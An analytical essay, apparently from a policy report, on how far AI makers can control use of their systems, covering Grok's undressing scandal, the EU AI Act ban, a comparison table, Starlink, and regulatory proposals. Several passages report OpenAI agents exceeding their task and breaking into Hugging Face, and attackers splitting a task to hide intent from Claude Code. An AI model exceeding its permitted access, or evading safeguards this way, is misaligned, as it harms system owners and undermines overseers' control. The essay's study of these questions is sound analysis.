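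The British media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X in January. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* reports that Ofcom later moved on to deciding whether X had met its legal duties, and that it disclosed new restrictions on Grok. The article also cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok had continued to make sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

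EU legislators were already revising the AI Act. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include a ban, but the member states' governments and the European Parliament each added one in 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The ban took effect on 2 December, a little over eleven months after the editing button appeared, which is quick for EU legislation but slow compared with how fast images from a chatbot spread.

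The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the law if its system is intended to make such material. It also breaks the law if it lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without making significant technical changes to it.

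The rule on safeguards matters most for Grok. If the law had covered only intended purpose, xAI could have answered that it offered the button for ordinary picture editing. Under the new rule, a provider must prevent misuse that it can foresee and correct misuse that it observes or that people report. Measures suggested in the amending law include cleaned training data, trained refusals, filters and abuse detection. Anthropic already uses much the same controls on its own service, so the EU has made similar controls compulsory for this use.

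The ban leaves several gaps:

- It does not cover partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays Politico, mentions a fake image of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. That image helped cause the outrage but would probably still be legal under the ban.
- The ban on use applies only to deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal activity. A teenager who undresses a classmate's photograph at home therefore seems to fall outside it, though criminal law may apply.
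- Regulators must take account of how a provider released its system, including open-source release, when they decide what corrections are reasonable. They may therefore demand less from the developer of a model that people have already downloaded.

Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta, under a separate law on online platforms, what they were doing about "nudification" apps. The Commission's guidelines on the new bans were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Coverage of the ban's first days mentions no fine or order under the AI Act against xAI or anyone else.

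Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. One day is too short to judge a ban. However, fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. A country without a regulator has nobody to investigate most of these websites.

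Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new rule or only needed to enforce the ones it had. The Digital Services Act, the law behind the questions to Google and the others, already required large platforms to assess and reduce serious risks, and she argues that it should have helped prevent the scandal. The Commission's investigation of X under that law was apparently still open in December. The new ban goes further than the older law by covering providers of undressing apps that have no social network attached. But the older law already gave the Commission grounds to act on Grok on X, and its slow progress is a reason to doubt that the new ban alone will bring quicker results.

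## What the cases have in common, and whether governance can work through deployment choices

The table shows ratings for the nine cases on the five conditions for control: visibility (telling uses apart), refusal (stopping a use), exclusivity (being the only supplier), containment (keeping the system where people put it) and authority (making the final decision). "Strong" means that a condition mostly held and "weak" that it mostly failed. The last row covers the European Union's control over makers, not a maker's control over its own system. The ratings are rough, and someone who weighs the evidence differently might change several by one step.

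| Case | Visibility | Refusal | Exclusivity | Containment | Authority | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT as a confidant | Partial | Partial | Weak | Strong | Strong | OpenAI runs every conversation but cannot always tell a novelist from a boy in danger |
| Claude as a hosted service | Partial | Partial | Weak | Partial | Partial | Anthropic keeps the weights, but banned users return and, by its account, rivals copy Claude's answers |
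| Llama's published weights | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Strong | Nobody overruled Meta, but every copy runs without Meta |
| GPT-2 while withheld | Not needed | Strong | Partial | Strong | Strong | OpenAI could hold back its own model, but two students published a similar one after six months |
| Nvidia's chips | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak | Nvidia can refuse a sale, but governments limit its customers and smugglers move chips on |
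| Claude at the Pentagon | Weak | Weak | Partial | Partial | Partial | Claude runs on networks that Anthropic cannot enter |
| Google's and Microsoft's withdrawals | Partial | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong | Each company could end its own service, but the customer could find another |
| AI agents in tests | Partial | Strong | Not needed | Weak | Strong | Agents left their permitted scope before anybody used the power to stop them |
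| The EU AI Act | Partial | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial | The law binds every supplier in the EU market but cannot recall published copies |

The ratings suggest that makers keep the most control when the product depends on their continuing service, when they can see how people use it, and when few others can supply it.

The evidence is strongest that developers have more control when they continue to run the service themselves. Anthropic supplied Claude in two ways, which allows a fairly clean comparison. It could ban customers of its own service, but on the Pentagon's classified networks it could neither read prompts nor switch the model off. Some of this is true by definition, since a company that runs a service can stop running it. A less obvious finding is that licences such as Meta's and Nvidia's achieve little without that power.

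Whether a company can see how its systems are used matters separately from whether it can cut off access. Microsoft could have disabled Unit 8200's storage at any time, but it acted only after journalists reported what the unit kept there. The effect of exclusivity is harder to test because no company in these cases remained the sole supplier for long.

The nine cases are also a small and unrepresentative sample. Most became public because something went wrong or because a company chose to publish them. A use that a developer prevented without anyone noticing would not appear in the table, so the table may understate how much control developers have.

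Four episodes fit the pattern badly:

- OpenAI hosted its agents, recorded their activity and alone held the research model. The pattern predicts firm control, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face.
- xAI had about as much control over Grok as any company here had over its product, but did not use it well enough to prevent the undressing scandal.
- Nvidia slowed Ethereum mining on cards it had already sold, because its driver could recognise that one use.
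- Anthropic had a model that officials wanted and could not easily replace, and the government excluded the company anyway.

The pattern therefore describes control over customers better than control over agents or governments. Even where it holds, it describes only what a company can prevent.

### Drones and satellite terminals

The war in Ukraine offers a test case outside AI. DJI, a Chinese manufacturer of consumer drones, sells drones that can largely work without the company's involvement. Its rules bar it from marketing or selling drones for military use, servicing drones it knows to be in military use, or helping anyone modify drones for that purpose, according to the BBC's *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine*. The Russian and Ukrainian armies were nevertheless both thought to be flying DJI drones in combat, according to AP's *DJI halts Russia, Ukraine business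 to prevent drone misuse*.

On 26 April 2022 DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine. Its spokesperson, Adam Lisberg, told Gordon (2022) that the aim was to "help ensure no one uses our drones in combat". A suspension makes new drones and repairs harder to get, but it does not ground the drones soldiers already have or stop a volunteer from buying one in a neighbouring country and driving it across the border.

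Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is different because a terminal is useless once the operator disconnects it. American sanctions prohibit selling Starlink to Russia, but Russian forces obtained terminals and mounted some on attack drones. SpaceX had blocked the service inside Russia. It stayed on in much of the occupied territory, partly at Ukraine's request, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*. SpaceX could refuse service, but it could not easily tell Russian terminals from Ukrainian ones, and disconnecting a whole stretch of the front would have cut off Ukrainian troops too.

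Ukraine's government solved much of this problem by registering Starlink terminals. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX began blocking those not on the approved list, as Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) report in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been ‘cut off’*. A Russian military blogger wrote that there were no alternatives "right now". Some Ukrainian forces were also cut off by mistake. Tetiana Chornovol, a Ukrainian officer, said two of her combat positions lost communication.

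The effect on the fighting is less clear. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister called the cut-off a catastrophe for the Russians, but Ukrainian officers told the Kyiv Independent that assaults had only slowed, or that they had noticed no change. One drone operator expected the cut-off to "only buy us a few weeks".

In October, SpaceX used the same kind of control against Ukraine's interests. NV's *SpaceX restricts Starlink use on Ukrainian military drones, disrupting missions* (2026) reports that the company imposed a speed limit of 100 miles per hour on military terminals, which disrupted several missions. The troops got no warning, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). According to Meduza's *Order to restrict Starlink’s operations in Ukraine came from White House* (2026), unnamed sources told Reuters that the order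 came from the White House, though one senior official said it did not come from the president.

DJI and Starlink both support the pattern. A product that depends on one company's continuing service gives that company control, but the Starlink case shows that it also gives a government a single company to pressure.

### Regulating applications

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, shares Dally's preference for regulating use and makes a fuller case for it in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He compares AI to the electric motor. A motor is a technology, while a blender or electric car that contains one is an application. Nobody can usefully say whether motors in general are safe, but people can list what they want from a car and what they want to prevent.

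Ng concludes that governments should regulate applications, with stricter rules for those that reach more people. He thinks limits based on a model's size are a mistake. He argues that the computing used to train a model is as poor a measure of danger as a motor's horsepower, since even a small motor can drive machinery in a bioweapons laboratory.

Regulating AI by application can work only if regulators can tell applications apart and stop the harmful ones, and if each system stays within its application. It matters less whether a system has only one supplier, because a law can bind every supplier at once. The EU AI Act supports Ng's view, since it imposes heavy duties on a company that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants but not on one that uses it to draft letters.

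The same example shows a weakness in the comparison with motors. Turning a blender into a weapon takes tools and skill, but a personnel department can turn a letter-writing assistant into a hiring tool by changing its instructions. The gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models in attacking browsers shows that capability also matters more than the comparison implies.

OpenAI's research model is a harder case for Ng because it attacked Hugging Face before it had any application. A 2026 Lawfare article on licensing warns that focusing on deployment misses some of the most serious future risks, which might come from companies' internal use. Ng's measure of reach makes this problem worse, because a model with no users would face the lightest rules.

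A defender of Ng can reply that breaking into computers is a harmful use whoever does it, and that the law already forbids it. Ng also wants large platforms to give researchers and journalists more information, and agencies to study concrete ways AI could cause a catastrophe. These measures would help outsiders notice a problem, but not necessarily before it caused damage.

Ng also thinks that the worst outcomes are too unlikely to justify rules on the technology. To illustrate how to estimate their likelihood, he multiplies three probabilities: 1 in 1,000 that a leading system adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity, 1 in 100 that other leading systems fail to expose or stop it, and 1 in 100 that it gains the means to do it. The result is 1 in 10 million over a century.

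Ng calls his assumptions debatable, and the events of July 2026 give reasons to question the first two. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and some knowingly went beyond their task. All of them ran on one developer's models, so they were not the independent guards that Ng had in mind. But if the first two probabilities were each 1 in 10, the result would be 1 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than his. Neither figure is a real estimate of the risk, and the gap between them shows that such a calculation should be given little weight.

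### Relying on slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also want most control to be applied where AI is used, and they expect society to have time to build it. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) distinguishes inventing AI methods from building products with them, and both from the slower process of people adopting those products. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from use, so a sudden jump in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in the world.

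Narayanan and Kapoor support this with history and data. Factories took nearly 40 years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Organisations move even more slowly where errors are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as how likely they are to commit a crime. Most used decades-old statistical techniques.

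In the meantime, they argue, organisations can build controls from methods engineers already know, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access its task requires. They expect less from training models to refuse harmful requests, because a model that writes a persuasive email cannot detect whether it is for marketing or fraud. The hackers exploited this limitation when they hid their purpose from Claude Code by dividing up the attack.

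Under this position, developers have to do little, but deployers must be able to see what a system is doing and stop it, and the system must stay within the access they gave it. OpenAI's agents found access that nobody had meant to give them. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that OpenAI had neglected the controls they recommend, since its agents shared a credential and staff did not act on the alarms. That answer is fair as long as engineers can find the unknown connections before an agent does.

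The claim about speed has exceptions too. People needed no new buildings or training to start confiding in ChatGPT. Within about two years, Claude was in so many American defence products that the Pentagon struggled to remove it. The essay is open about leaving military AI out of its analysis, but this excludes one of the most important areas where AI might be used.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the argument's two main claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it well enough without first solving alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor clarified in a later guide on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that by "normal" they did not mean trivial, and that society also needs to prepare for risks more diffuse than a catastrophe. They have also conceded that an attacker need not wait for an organisation to adopt anything,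 so their case on misuse rests on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

### Keeping models hosted

Toby Shevlane, then at Oxford, put more responsibility on the developer in *Structured Access* (2022). The paper starts from the fact that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can't allow only good uses by choosing how much of the information to share, because people get either too little to run the model or enough to do whatever they like with it.

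For example, Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, might give offensive answers, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. But people could find substitutes online. A developer also cannot take back information it has released, or stop recipients from passing it on.

Shevlane therefore recommends keeping the model on the developer's servers and letting people use it remotely. The developer can then set use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from removing those limits or building their own version. The same idea applies to laboratories that print DNA to order and screen customers' requests.

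Structured access requires a developer to see how its model is used, refuse some uses, and keep the model under its control. Hosting the model helps with all three. The developer needs to be the only supplier of such a model only if it aims to prevent a use everywhere. Anthropic's filters and bans support the argument for structured access, since Meta can't filter requests or ban users when others run Llama on their own hardware.

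Distillation is evidence against the idea that governance can work through deployment choices. Shevlane foresaw that users might train a copy on a model's answers, and suggested limiting how much each user may ask. But a limit per user does not stop someone who controls 24,000 accounts. Published models such as Kimi K3 are a different problem, because a fraudster whom Anthropic turns away can use one of them instead. A defender of deployment controls can reply that even imperfect ones make misuse harder, as they apparently did when Zhipu gave up trying to extract Fable's cyber skills.

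Hosting also lets a developer later allow uses it once prohibited, or prohibit uses it once allowed. When Shevlane wrote, OpenAI did not want customers to build open-ended chatbots with GPT-3, the model it hosted at the time. He thought the company would probably accept a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. OpenAI later launched an open-ended chatbot of its own, ChatGPT. It may have had good reasons, such as better safety training, but the company making the decision stood to profit from it.

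### Limiting access to chips and weights

Some researchers would rather restrict the inputs to AI than its uses. In the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), which summarises a report on governing computing power by Haydn Belfield and others, Belfield says that governing models as people deploy them "could prove futile, like chasing shadows". He compares controls on chips, which are physical and made by few companies, to controls on uranium, an input that also goes through a long and expensive process.

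The report suggests an international registry of chips and a "start switch" that would require several parties to approve risky training runs. It describes these ideas as exploratory and warns that a registry might create a black market in untraceable "ghost chips".

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have proposed a broader policy of nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and other malicious people. As Toner summarises in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, governments would track advanced chips, developers would guard the weights of models that people could misuse, and safeguards would stop those models from helping attackers.

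Unlike the other proposals, limits on chips and weights don't require anyone to know what each user is doing, which is a large advantage. They do require that the chips and weights stay contained, that equivalents aren't available elsewhere, and that governments cooperate on enforcement. Nvidia's reliance on a few suppliers strengthens the case for these limits. Smuggling, rented data centres, and open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by months weaken it.

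Kapoor and Narayanan made this objection in a 2026 exchange with the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view that AI will change the economy slowly but thought its unpredictable dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they answer that nonproliferation can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a few months at most. To delay it longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and then access to hosted ones. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say where these restrictions would stop.

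Supporters of nonproliferation can reply that even a short delay is worth having. Helen Toner, a critic of the approach, writes that when she presses its advocates, many want only a delay of a year or two, protection against theft and time for defenders to prepare. She also accepts that export controls may limit who can build the largest computing clusters, which can contain hundreds of thousands of chips, though they cannot stop someone from running eight chips in a basement.

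### Preparing society before a capability spreads

Toner's own proposal starts from the fact that a given level of AI ability gets cheaper to match over time, even as the best models cost more to train. Terrorists who want help with a virus need only a certain level of ability, so a policy against them has to restrict access to that level permanently.

She asks readers to imagine that building a nuclear weapon required less uranium each year. Governments would eventually have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become both more invasive and less effective.

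Toner calls the time between when people can clearly forecast a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". Suppose testers see an ability coming three months before the first model has it, and an open-weight model with the same ability follows six months after the first. Defenders then have nine months. If hospitals need two years to replace vulnerable software, they will be exposed for the remaining fifteen months. Society can lengthen the buffer by forecasting earlier or delaying open releases, and can make better use of it by starting work at once.

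Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what that work might be. They divide the path to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to wider damage. Usage policies, hosting and chip controls act on development and spread. Adaptation acts on the remaining steps, and would work like this against fraudulent letters in a bank's name:

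- **Avoidance** makes the use harder or riskier. The bank could protect its list of customers, and the police could prosecute more fraudsters.
- **Defence** stops the use from succeeding. Filters could catch the letters, and customers could learn to ring the bank before paying.
- **Remedy** limits the damage afterwards. The bank could freeze the transfer or reimburse the customer.

None of this depends on which model wrote the letter. Bernardi and colleagues argue that adaptation will matter more as the number of developers grows. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match that performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing than GPT-3 had required.

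This position needs less developer control than the others. It requires only that developers look for dangerous abilities and tell people about them, and that some exclusivity lasts while defenders prepare. Two cases support the position. OpenAI gained months by withholding GPT-2, and Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos.

The Firefox test is a warning, because a fix protects users only once they receive it. Governments can also waste the time, as several EU countries did by failing to appoint regulators for the AI Act. In the confidant case, few people prepared for emotional dependence, which nobody had clearly forecast.

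Toner concedes much of this. She writes that adaptation may not prevent a catastrophe if progress is very fast, and she does not claim that it would work against AI systems that escape human control. She replies that thousands of companies, hospitals and local governments can each do something useful without waiting for a treaty. Kapoor and Narayanan add that many of these defences are worth having even if the threat does not come from AI. They admit the US government is bad at this sort of patient work, and suspect this is why dramatic restrictions look attractive.

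Advocates of restriction and advocates of adaptation disagree partly about emphasis. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the report on computing power and the paper on adaptation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025) likewise treats AI systems that detect attacks as an addition to export controls and companies' pledges. It argues that those measures cannot keep up with software that is "cheap to copy".

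### A few companies deciding for everyone

Strong developer control has a drawback, because a developer that can stop fraud can also stop research, journalism or political activity it dislikes. Anthropic decides which laboratories may ask its best models about dangerous viruses, and it bans millions of accounts, some of them by mistake. For several days, xAI effectively decided that people could use Grok to undress strangers in photos. The public did not elect the managers of either company, and Hegseth made this point against Anthropic with some justification.

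Restrictions can also protect the companies that ask for them. Ng argues that some large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to obtain rules that smaller competitors and open-source developers cannot afford to follow. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if thousands of products rely on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Only the staff of a few companies would have the deep access needed to study that model's safety.

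Shevlane proposes regulating developers by law. Governments already forbid shops to sell alcohol to children, and they could likewise tell AI companies whom to refuse and what access to give outside researchers. An independent body could also make these decisions for many developers. The technical controls would stay in place, but people accountable to the public would decide how to use them.

Customers cannot see whether a company applies its own rules fairly, but outside auditors could check. Ng's proposal to open large platforms to researchers and journalists would serve a similar purpose, as would independent appeals for people whose accounts a developer has closed. Audits restrict freedom much less than licences do, but an auditor who may only publish findings cannot force a company to change its decisions.

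Open release is a different approach, since anyone can use a copy of the model without permission. Bernardi and colleagues credit it with spreading decision-making and allowing outside scrutiny, though they also link open models to sexual images of children and of people who did not consent. Shevlane doubts that open release spreads power as much as people assume, because it lets each user run a model but gives them no say over how others use it. Handcuffs are widely available, he points out, but mainly help the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people. Similarly, an employee has no authority to use workplace surveillance software on the boss.

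Shevlane is right about tools that strengthen people who already have authority. He is less convincing about a clinic or a newspaper that could lose a hosted service overnight. An open model gives such users an alternative, which limits what a developer can demand of them even if they never switch. Developers can openly release models that add little danger and host those that add a lot, as Meta already does to some extent, but somebody still has to decide which models belong in each group.

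Handing that decision to a government also concentrates power. Lawfare warns that licences issued under unclear rules might reward good relations with officials as much as good safety work. Kapoor and Narayanan list worrying examples of state control, including Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. Courts can restrain officials who abuse such power, but they disagreed in Anthropic's dispute, where one court restrained the government and another sided with it.
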